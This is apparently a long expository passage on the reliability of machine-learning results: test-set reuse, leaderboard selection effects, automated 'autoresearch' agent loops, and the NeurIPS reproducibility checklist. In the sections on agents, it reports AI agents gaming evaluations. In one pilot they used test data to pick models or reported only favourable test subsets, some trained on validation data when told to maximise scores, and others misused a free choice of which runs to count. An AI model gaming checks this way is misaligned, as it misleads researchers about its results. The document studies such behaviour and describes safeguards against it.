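Schaeffer, Kazdan and twelve colleagues proposed a remedy in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), with the min-p critique as a sample submission. They point out that the main conferences have no official way to attach a correction to a published paper or force its withdrawal. Critics turn to social media or smaller venues instead, where their work has less authority or fewer readers. One critique in the online journal Distill received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

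The new track would have its own reviewing rules, which would require a critique to have strong evidence and to concern a central claim of an influential paper. The paper's original authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the paper. The proposal is modeled on the track for datasets and benchmarks, which NeurIPS created because its ordinary reviewing standards suited such work poorly.

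The proposal also discusses objections. One is that conferences already accept some critiques, such as the award-winning work by Agarwal and colleagues on unreliable Atari rankings. Others are that a special track could attract petty or hostile submissions, and that refutations can themselves be wrong. The proposal cites a critique of a defence against adversarial attacks, in which the critics had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. It recommends strict review and a right of reply to address these risks, and a pilot to see whether the track works.

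Reviewers have raised similar concerns about the min-p critique itself, which conferences have rejected more than once. Schaeffer has given the only account of those reviews. One reviewer objected to "going after" a single paper or group, and another said the proposed standards were largely well known. Several suggested submitting to a workshop or a reproducibility venue. Schaeffer's team added the p-less paper as a second case and submitted the work to ICML 2026, which referred it for an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct". The ethics reviewer advised removing or neutralising the accusatory framing. The team could have done that and kept all the recalculations, because the case against the paper's claims rests on them and not on any judgement about motives.

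According to Schaeffer, machine-learning conferences still had no mechanism for correcting published work at the end of April 2026, ten months after the proposal for such a track. It is unclear whether any adopted one later that year.

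## Reused test sets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

Conferences seldom correct published claims, so the field relies mainly on later experiments to sort good methods from bad. Many of those experiments use the same few benchmarks. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, according to an article Moritz Hardt wrote for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and the researchers probably ran many more evaluations than they reported. In theory, so much reuse of a standard test set of only 10,000 images could make the scores meaningless. When researchers tested the methods on new images, the accuracy figures did not hold, but the rankings of methods mostly did. This result is the strongest evidence that a field working by trial and error can still make reliable progress.

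### How reuse can inflate a score

A test set gives a fair estimate of a network's accuracy if nobody used it to design the network. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that this condition fails as soon as a team changes its model in response to a test score.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied how far this can go. Suppose a contest has 10,000 test images with two possible answers for each, and an entrant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. The lists score 50% on average, and the best scores about 51.6%. The entrant then keeps the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and takes a majority vote on each image. These lists average only about 50.4%, but the vote combines their small advantages, so the resulting answers score about 57% on the test images, even though the same method would score 50% on new ones.

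When researchers pick the best of k unrelated models on n test examples, the inflation in the best score grows roughly as √(ln k / n), so it rises very slowly with k. It can grow as √(k / n) if they use earlier scores to build later models, and researchers do this because they start from whatever did well in previous papers.

### New images for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection and labelled them according to the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs posted on Flickr in a similar period to the originals, and paid online workers to check that each one matched its category. They then tested image classifiers from a decade of research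 on the new images.

On new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. The newest models generally lost the least, which suggests that years of tuning to the old test images did not cause the drop. If tuning had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, because they followed the most tuning. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on the old ImageNet test set to 1.1.

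Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. They illustrate this with a small model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount c, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − c

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The last column of the table applies this formula with c set to 0.45 for every model.

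| CIFAR-10 model | Old test set | New test set | Predicted from harder images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Shake-Shake with cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 73.0 |

A single number predicts all six results to within half a point, which is less than the sampling error. No special robustness is therefore needed to explain the newest models' smaller losses, and there is no sign that these models overfitted more than the old ones.

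The reason the new images were harder is less clear. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed in what share of workers had picked each image as a match for its category. In the version with the most obvious images, which 93% of workers picked on average, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. In the version closest to the original, which 73% picked on average, it was 11.8 points lower. So small changes in how people select images can move accuracy by about 14 points. But an average of 71% of workers picked the original images, so by this measure the closest version should have been slightly easier.

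Recht and colleagues also concede they cannot rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Such overfitting would make a model's error rate look too low, but it would not affect a choice between two models.

*Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) used a rebuilt test set for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages of text, and likewise found no overfitting from reuse.

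### Evidence from 120 contests

Rebuilding a test set always risks changing its difficulty. Contests on the website Kaggle avoid this problem because the organisers usually split one test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the contest and can adjust their models to raise those scores. Their private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner.

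In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests that used accuracy, the average difference was usually within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger gaps. One had not split its data randomly, and the other four had test sets that were very small or effectively so. One of these four had only 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000, but they were all brain recordings from the same seven people.

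Signs of overfitting were more common among the best submissions. In one contest to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, the top 10% of submissions scored about a point higher on the public test set than on the private one. Chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.24 points between test sets of that size, so the overfitting was probably real but mild. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

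They compared scores and deliberately did not study changes in rank. When hundreds of entrants have almost the same score, a little noise can move someone many places even without overfitting. Their result therefore shows that public scores were roughly right, but not that the public leader usually won. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports a similar pattern in later data, with public and private scores generally moving in parallel, though with considerable variance.

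Kaggle entrants also have a strong reason to avoid overfitting, because they know that prizes depend on their scores on hidden data. Researchers usually face no such final test, so they may overfit more than Kaggle entrants do.

### Why the worst case did not happen

In the voting trick, the entrant learns a little from each of 1,000 scores. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. With a margin of one point, an entrant guessing at random would see only a few of the 1,000 scores and have almost nothing to combine. Researchers may follow a similar rule without meaning to, because they mostly build on methods that clearly beat the previous best.

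An accidental feature of the test set is also less likely to reverse the order of two models that find the same images difficult, because much of the noise cancels out when they are compared, as with the medical-imaging methods. Recht and colleagues noticed that the networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors, but said their experiments gave little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

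A third possibility applies to benchmarks with many categories. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that overfitting through reuse is much harder when there are many possible answers. A random guess is right half the time in the invented contest but only one time in 1,000 on ImageNet.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sums up the field's method in a few rules. Researchers may do anything they like with the training data, and then they rank the results on the test set. They don't need a theory or hypothesis, because the benchmark is supposed to filter out whatever doesn't work. LeCun also argued that useful techniques usually come before the theory behind them, but Hardt asks how researchers can tell which techniques are useful.

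Hardt accepts most of the standard complaints about benchmarks, including that they reward gaming and narrow the goals of research. In the article for the Max Planck Institute, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers put test sets on the internet after statisticians had said to lock them away. Hardt thinks benchmarks worked anyway because their main use is to rank models. The order of the models tends to stay the same from one dataset to another, even though their accuracy often changes sharply.

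*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested this on a new dataset made as different from ImageNet as possible. The new dataset is the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but shares none of its categories. A program chose the images from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine designs from scratch on these images, from AlexNet (2012) to much newer ones. They decided in advance which hyperparameters to tune and gave every design the same tuning budget.

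The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on the messier ImageNot, so on both datasets the best design was right about 1.5 times as often as AlexNet. Every network was trained on new images, so no design could succeed through memorised details of ImageNet. The experiment therefore retested the designs, whereas Recht and colleagues mostly tested networks that were already trained.

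The incorrect labels did little harm to the ranking. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a theoretical result from Hardt's group that helps to explain this. If annotators are unreliable, collecting one label for each of many images is better for ranking models than collecting several labels for each of a few.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of measurement. They argue that ImageNet scores support claims about which models are better, but cannot measure a model's error rate on image classification in general. They also mention a weaker result from an earlier study that retrained ImageNet models on other image collections, where the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.86 for large datasets but 0.55 overall.

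A benchmark can be used in this way to weed out methods that don't work, but not wrong explanations of why a method works. Researchers adopted batch normalization because it improved results on ImageNet, and the doubtful explanation of why it worked spread with it.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

All this evidence concerns reuse by a whole community. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured what happens when researchers choose their settings directly by test score. They list well-known examples, including the official PyTorch program for ImageNet, which checks each stage of training on the same images that researchers use for their reported score and keeps the best version.

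They used five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a simplified digit-recognition task called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks (RTE, MRPC and CoLA). On each benchmark, they ran each of eight models 30 times. For each run, they split the data at random into new training, validation and test sets, trained the model with 30 randomly chosen configurations, and recorded both scores for each configuration. They trained 8 × 30 × 30 = 7,200 models per benchmark, or 36,000 in all.

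They picked the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score from the same 30. The inflation is the difference between the test scores of these two picks. If the configuration chosen on validation data scores 67.9% on the test set and the best test score among the 30 is 69.6%, the inflation is 1.7 points. The last two columns of the table show how many of the eight models overtook another model, based on averages over all 30 runs.

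| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation (points) | Overtook if only one model was tuned on the test set | Overtook if all were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | about 740 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | about 510 | 1.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | about 750 | 1.3 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | about 1,760 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |

Inflation was largest on the benchmark with the smallest test set. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. One reason is that choosing by test score and choosing by validation score often picked the same configuration, as happened in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs. Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on the new test set that Recht and colleagues had built. The inflation disappeared there, with configurations chosen by test score averaging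 86.12% and those chosen by validation score averaging 86.16%.

When every model was tuned on the test set, all the scores rose by similar amounts. The top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. The only changes in ranking were two swaps between models ranked next to each other, whose scores differed by 0.3 points or less, far below the variation between runs.

When only one model at a time was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. On RTE, BERT scored 67.9% without this tuning and ranked fifth; with it, BERT scored 69.6% and ranked third. Fregonara and colleagues also cite an audit by Koleiev and colleagues, who deliberately tuned one model on the test data and got it into the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

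As Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, the CIFAR-10 result adds little evidence that rankings are stable, because those eight models were too far apart for tuning to change much. Averaging over 30 runs also makes rankings look steadier than they would in a typical paper. Within a single run, tuning every model on the test set reordered between 1 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models on average, depending on the benchmark. Repeating a run with new data and seeds, but no test-set tuning, reordered between 2.5 and 7.2 pairs. Ordinary noise is therefore a bigger problem than test-set tuning for someone who does only one run.

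The experiment also used random search, which picks each configuration without using earlier scores. Someone who uses test scores to decide what to try next could overfit more, as could an AI agent that runs hundreds of experiments against the same validation set. Every model also got exactly 30 configurations, whereas researchers often tune their own method more than the methods they compare it with.

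### Close contests and the choice of tasks

Rankings are most likely to carry over to new data when the models' scores are far apart. The nine designs in the ImageNot experiment spanned 28 points on ImageNet, an average of 3.5 points between neighbours, but many papers report gains of a point or less. Recht and colleagues compared two top ImageNet models, PNASNet and NASNet, and found that PNASNet led by 82.9% to 82.5% on the old images. On new images both scored 72.2%, with NASNet marginally ahead. A benchmark that tracks ten years of progress well can therefore still be a poor guide to which of this year's papers has the better method.

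Better labels can also shrink small gains. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one reasonable label, such as a photograph of a desk that also shows a computer. When experts listed all the acceptable labels for each image, the models ranked in much the same order, but the gains from one to the next were smaller.

The choice of tasks also affects how models rank. Dehghani and colleagues took scores for more than 55 models from the study of transformer variants by Narang and colleagues, and recalculated the rankings using only some of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three models. On another benchmark, for models that process long texts, leaving out one task sometimes changed the winner.

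A method's success depends partly on which tasks the community happens to have adopted, an effect known as the benchmark lottery. Reviewers strengthen the effect by asking for results on the usual benchmarks. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, an older collection of language tests, involve comparing pieces of text, which may favour transformers over other designs.

The SuperGLUE result from Dehghani and colleagues does not contradict the ImageNot experiment. Many of the transformer variants were almost equally good, so noise alone would reorder them from one set of tasks to the next. The researchers did not separate that noise from real differences in what the models do well. Either cause weakens a claim of a small general improvement, but only real differences would justify choosing a different model for each task.

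Hardt doubts that the stability of the ImageNet years extends to language models. Each company trains on its own collection of web text, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. Hardt suggests giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it. When a benchmark combines many tasks, adding weak models can also change the order of the strong ones. Suppose a benchmark adds up each model's ranks and the lowest total wins. Model A beats B on two tasks and loses to B on a third, so A wins with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 against 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Now add two models that lose to both on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while B's stays at 5, so B wins.

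### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. Users keep supplying new questions, so there is no fixed test set to reuse, but companies can still test several versions of a model and pick the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a few companies tested many versions privately and made only their chosen one public. Meta tested 27 in the period before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, while 83 open models together received about 30%.

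The Arena's operators disputed the analysis. They said they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so a company cannot simply advertise its highest test result. They also said that any company was welcome to submit more models, and that it was not unfair if some chose to test more than others.

Their rule prevents a company from claiming a score for a model that nobody can use. The rule alone does not prevent a selection effect, because the company can release whichever version scored highest. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above their average by luck alone. New votes after the release would correct this error if the published score excluded the votes that led the company to choose that version.

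If the versions really differed, however, choosing the highest scorer would also tend to produce a model that users like better, and new votes would confirm it. The operators have a good case that this is ordinary product development. But a company that tests 27 versions has more chances to fit its model to the Arena's voters than a company that tests only one. Its model is in much the same position as the one in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment that was tuned on the test set while its rivals were not.

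## Automated trial and error: the autoresearch experiments

In Bouthillier and Varoquaux's survey, authors typically trained their models fewer than 50 times to explore settings. An AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) can complete more training runs than that in one night. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a 630-line program that lets an agent improve the training of a small language model by trial and error.

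### The loop and its log

The agent reads the training code and the earlier results, then changes something, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. It trains the model for exactly five minutes, according to Karpathy's launch post, which Garry's List quotes. It then measures the loss on validation text in bits per byte. If the loss is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

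VentureBeat reported that the agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day run, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, according to Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026). It made these changes to a 12-layer model. *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (Blockchain News, 2026) reports that Karpathy then applied them to a model twice as deep. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

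Critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was only AutoML, the automated search for settings and network designs that companies have used for years. He replied that, unlike the older methods, an agent can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments. His reply is fair, but the selection effect applies to both kinds of search.

Autoresearch is unusually informative because it logs every experiment, including the failures that published papers usually leave out. Each entry gives the score, a short description, and whether the agent kept the change, discarded it, or recorded a crash. Readers can use this record to work out how many successes to expect from luck.

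### How many useless changes would pass

Suppose all 700 changes were useless, so that the scores differed only by chance. By the time the agent has tried k changes, it has k + 1 scores, including the starting model's, and each is equally likely to be the best. The k-th change therefore has a 1/(k + 1) chance of beating everything before it. The expected number of useless changes that the agent keeps is

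1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

This number does not depend on how noisy the runs are, though it would under a different rule for keeping changes. The table assumes that repeated runs have a standard deviation σ of 0.001 bits per byte. The last column shows how many useless changes would also pass a second run with a new seed, judged against the same score as the first run.

| Rule for keeping a change | Useless changes kept, out of 700 | Still passing after a second run |
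|---|---|---|
| Better than the starting model's true average | 350 | 175 |
| Better than that average by 0.002 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Better than that average by 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Better than the best score so far (autoresearch) | 6 | 1 |

Running each change the agent kept one more time would therefore remove about five of the six lucky ones. The remaining one would probably come from the first few trials, when there were few scores to beat.

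The true number of useless changes kept could be higher or lower than six. A real improvement replaces the old record with a single new score, which useless changes can beat more easily by luck. One large improvement halfway through the 700 trials would raise the expected number of useless changes kept to about 11. But many changes do real harm and almost never pass, which lowers the number. We therefore can't tell from the count of 20 how many of the changes were real improvements.

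The size of the overnight run's improvement suggests that luck doesn't explain all of it. If all 126 changes were useless, the best would still appear to improve on the starting score by 2.6σ on average, or 0.0026 if σ is 0.001. The actual improvement was 0.0282. For luck to explain all of that, σ would have to be about 0.011, roughly 1% of the loss. In a similar contest described in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), the rule for accepting a record implies a σ of about 0.04% of the loss. Five-minute runs may be noisier than that, but probably not 25 times noisier.

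Retesting changes on the larger model removes those that only had a lucky seed on the small one, just as rerunning them with a new seed does. The luck doesn't carry over to the larger model. Retesting there also removes changes that help only small models. If each change had to beat the larger baseline by two standard deviations of the difference, only about one useless change in 44 would pass.

Karpathy reported that the changes added up and carried over to the larger model, but the 11% saving is for all of them together. It is good evidence that the changes work as a group, since 20 useless changes would on average save nothing. It is weaker evidence for any one of them, because 15 real improvements and five useless changes could give the same total. The timing is also somewhat noisy, because a model counts as matching GPT-2 when it passes a set score on a benchmark called CORE, and the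 project's documentation on Mintlify warns that CORE can be noisy. Karpathy later reported that a second round had cut the time further, to 1.65 hours, through new code as well as new settings.

Ablations can show which changes in a bundle are useless. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which the company ran ablations with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents made about 10,000 runs, and the company published all the logs. After the most thorough round of ablations, Opus's method needed about 20 fewer training steps, because some of the parts it had collected were harmful. The agents rarely started ablations themselves.

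### Climbing noise and wearing out the validation set

A loop of this kind can keep changes that scored better only because their runs were lucky. It can also overfit the validation set by accumulating changes that help only on those particular texts. One user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. Testing on fresh texts would reveal overfitting but not a lucky random seed, because a network that trained unusually well may score well on any text.

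Some agents have clearly kept changes that improved the score only by chance. In one of Karpathy's early sessions, the last "improvement" the agent kept was a new random seed. According to the report on a later session, changing the seed did not help there, and an earlier gain from a different learning-rate schedule did not reproduce. Google researchers had a similar problem when they used AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) attributes a large early drop in error to "climbing randomness". The paper's main results come from separate data, so the false gain did not affect them.

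The risk of mistaking chance for improvement probably grows as a search goes on. *Rehearse* (2026) analyses the logs of an automated system called AutoSOTA. In the first two rounds, 70% of the agent's changes improved the score, by an average of 3.6%. From the sixth round on, 43% improved it, by an average of 0.3%. If the agent compares each change with a single earlier run, a useless change will look like an improvement half the time. Late gains as small as 0.3% are therefore hard to trust without knowing how much the scores vary by chance.

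The evidence on reusing validation sets is more reassuring. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude Opus agents work on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw their validation scores but not the validation data. On all eight tasks, scores on separate test data rose along with the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting.

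Bertran and colleagues think the reason is that successful methods are simple to describe. They had another model compress each method into 32 tokens and gave the description to a fresh agent, which had the training data but no validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it. A 32-token description has little room for accidental features of the validation set.

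They also tried telling the agent only whether each attempt beat the previous best, a stricter version of the Ladder algorithm. The agents did just as well on hidden data. This version also comes with a guarantee. If the agent can receive at most N different sequences of answers, then with probability 1 − δ the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy is at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of validation examples. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, N is about 14 million. Because only its logarithm matters, the limit with 5,000 examples is still just 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points when N is 1. (Both figures use a δ of 0.05/7, so that the guarantee covers all seven improvements together.) The gaps that the researchers measured were 1.9 points or less.

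The agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. None of these inflated gains remained when a fresh agent worked from a short description, but the same test also wrongly flagged six of the other 64 checkpoints.

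The experiment is weaker evidence about climbing noise, which means keeping changes that scored better by chance. The hidden data tested the same trained network, so a lucky random seed would have looked good there too. The fresh agents did train new networks, but a tolerance of 5% is too loose to catch small lucky gains, since the whole improvement in Karpathy's overnight run was 2.8%.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, check whether apparent gains are just noise. Their loop uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to improve the training of programs that steer spacecraft. The agent can search freely, but the researchers credit a gain only after it passes an audit. They measure how much scores vary between seeds, rerun the best configuration with new seeds, and undo the agent's changes one at a time to see which mattered. On both test problems, the final program beat the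 baseline by many standard deviations. A random search over the same settings did worse, and on the harder problem, docking without entering a forbidden zone, it found no usable program.

Other experiments keep the final test out of the search. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a project to make AI agents use fewer tokens, rejects any candidate that fails on the held-out benchmark and never feeds the result back into the search. For *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), researchers assembled the final test data only after the agent had finished, noting that an agent with internet access could otherwise download such data.

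### Speed records and scientific benchmarks

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. In April 2026 the research organisation METR classified all 77 records set since May 2024, which together had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the recent records were credited to an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, meaning they took little originality. But one of the agents found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the software silently ignored a setting.

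METR warns against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, because the agents have only four records, and these resemble recent human ones. Shallow and moderate ideas also produced most of the contest's total speed-up. Like published papers, the list of records leaves out failed attempts, both by people and by agents. METR (2026) later proposed comparing people and agents by cost, which would include the money spent on failed attempts. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

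Prime Intellect's August experiment shows how newer agents handle noise. The company gave 18 models the optimizer-only version of the contest and cut off their internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to do eight training runs with its method, using seeds it could not choose. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand claims. Prime Intellect adopted these rules because agents had previously abused their freedom to choose how many runs to count.

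The best model, Claude Fable 5, reduced the number of training steps from 3,290 to 2,726. The human record is 2,600. Most models had similar ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad seed or a bug in their own code. Stronger ones tested borderline ideas on three seeds, used eight only when the result looked promising, and went back to remove parts that no longer helped. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise instead of relying on the figure in its instructions, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

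The eight-run rule would also be practical for autoresearch if it were applied only to the 20 changes that the agent kept. That would take 160 runs, less than a quarter of the number the search had already used. Checking all 700 changes would take 5,600.

The ranking of the models is somewhat uncertain, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the best one. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 finished only 10 steps apart, so their order means little, but Fable 5's lead of almost 200 steps is probably real.

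Agents have also improved on published results outside language modelling. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 scientific benchmarks, from forecasting forest carbon to finding dead trees in images. In a pilot study with the original code and data, agents cheated on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using test data to choose a model or by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test set. For the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues kept the test data out of the agents' reach and had a separate agent do the scoring, and they found no cheating.

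At least one agent beat the best published method on every benchmark. Opus had the largest average gain, 10.4%. Because the scores came from data the agents had never seen, the larger gains can't be the result of overfitting to the validation set. The smallest gains, such as 1.1% on a protein benchmark, are less certain because each is the best result from four agents. Most of the gains came from ordinary engineering, such as tuning the learning rate or choosing a larger network. If 12 hours of such work can beat the best published method, that method was probably a weak baseline.

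### Judging designs and reproducing claims

A loop would waste fewer runs and accept fewer lucky changes if the agent could reject bad experiments before running them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether 12 language models could identify such experiments. The researchers took 1,099 research plans from ICLR submissions, removed the results, and asked each model whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They used the reviewers' soundness scores to determine the correct answers.

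The models approved 74.0% of the weak plans on average. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the weak plans, but their approval of good plans also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%. The stricter instructions did not make the models better at telling good plans from weak ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the models would have been right 59% of the time with the first instructions and 58% with the second, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate under the first instructions, at about 70%, but rejected every plan under the second.

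The reviewers had seen the finished papers, so their scores may partly reflect results that the models could not see. Ho and colleagues therefore asked researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers rated weak. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the August speedrun suggests that newer ones have better judgment, at least about their own experiments.

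Agents could also help by retesting published work, which people seldom have time to do. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim and decided in advance which result would count as a successful reproduction. The table shows how often the best agent succeeded.

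| What the papers' authors had released | Best agent | Claims reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| No code | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

We can learn little about the papers from these failures, because the agents made many mistakes of their own. Their most common error was to write the whole method without checking any part against the numbers in the paper. Failed attempts used on average 29% of the computing time allowed, so most agents gave up early. The other two agents were Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, and none of the four is among the strongest models. In Prime Intellect's contest, Muse Spark 1.2 closed 9% of the gap to the human record, compared with 82% for Fable 5.

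For now, a successful reproduction by an agent is much more informative than a failed one. But a success usually means only that the agent obtained the published number again under the original conditions, which would not reveal a weak baseline.

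## The NeurIPS checklist, shared code and error bars

People and agents can rerun an experiment more easily when its authors explain exactly what they did. Since 2019, NeurIPS has required authors to complete a checklist about this when they submit a paper.

### What the checklist asks

The NeurIPS organisers introduced the checklist because papers kept leaving gaps in their descriptions of experiments. According to Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), they tried a first version on the papers accepted in 2018. In 2019 they required authors to fill it in both at submission and with the final version. The 2021 organisers added questions about limitations and effects on society. They also moved the checklist into the paper template so that authors would consider the questions while writing, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues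 explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021).

Authors now answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to 16 items and justify their answers. The table summarises four of the items, which Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) reprint in *ML-AutoResearch* with their own answers.

| Item | What authors must answer | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | Does the paper give open access to both, with instructions for reproducing the main results? | Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless code is central to its contribution |
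| Settings | Does it give all training and test details, including hyperparameters and how the authors chose them? | Full details can go in an appendix or with the code |
| Statistical significance | Does it report error bars or similar information? | Authors should explain which sources of variation the bars cover and how they calculated them |
| Computing resources | Does it give the resources needed for each experiment? | Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more, for example on failed experiments |

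The last item is the only one that mentions failed experiments, and it covers how much computing they used, not how many there were. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, an earlier version of the list, included the range of hyperparameters considered and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. So did ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a 2021 language-processing conference. The 2026 NeurIPS list has no question about the number of runs, although readers need that number to estimate the selection effect.

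NeurIPS rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing. However, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that they may use the checklist as a tool and that a "no" answer is typically not grounds for rejection. The checklist instructions, reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), include a possible reason for leaving out error bars: "it would be too computationally expensive".

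### What the organisers found

Pineau and colleagues analysed the checklist answers from 2019. For many questions, papers with a "yes" had a higher acceptance rate. Careful authors probably write better papers and also have more to report, so this does not show that the answers influenced the decisions. Pineau and colleagues also warn that the paper's topic or the reviewers' expectations could explain the pattern.

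In 36% of submissions, the authors considered error bars not applicable to their results. Most of these papers can't have been purely theoretical, because 89% of all submissions claimed to describe how the authors ran their experiments. At least 25% of submissions (36 + 89 − 100) must therefore be in both groups.

The conference also began to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers on new algorithms. Authors provided code with 74.4% of final papers, up from less than half the year before. Reviewers noted in 5,298 reviews that code was available with the original submission, in 2,255 that they had looked at it, and in 1,315 that they had found it useful.

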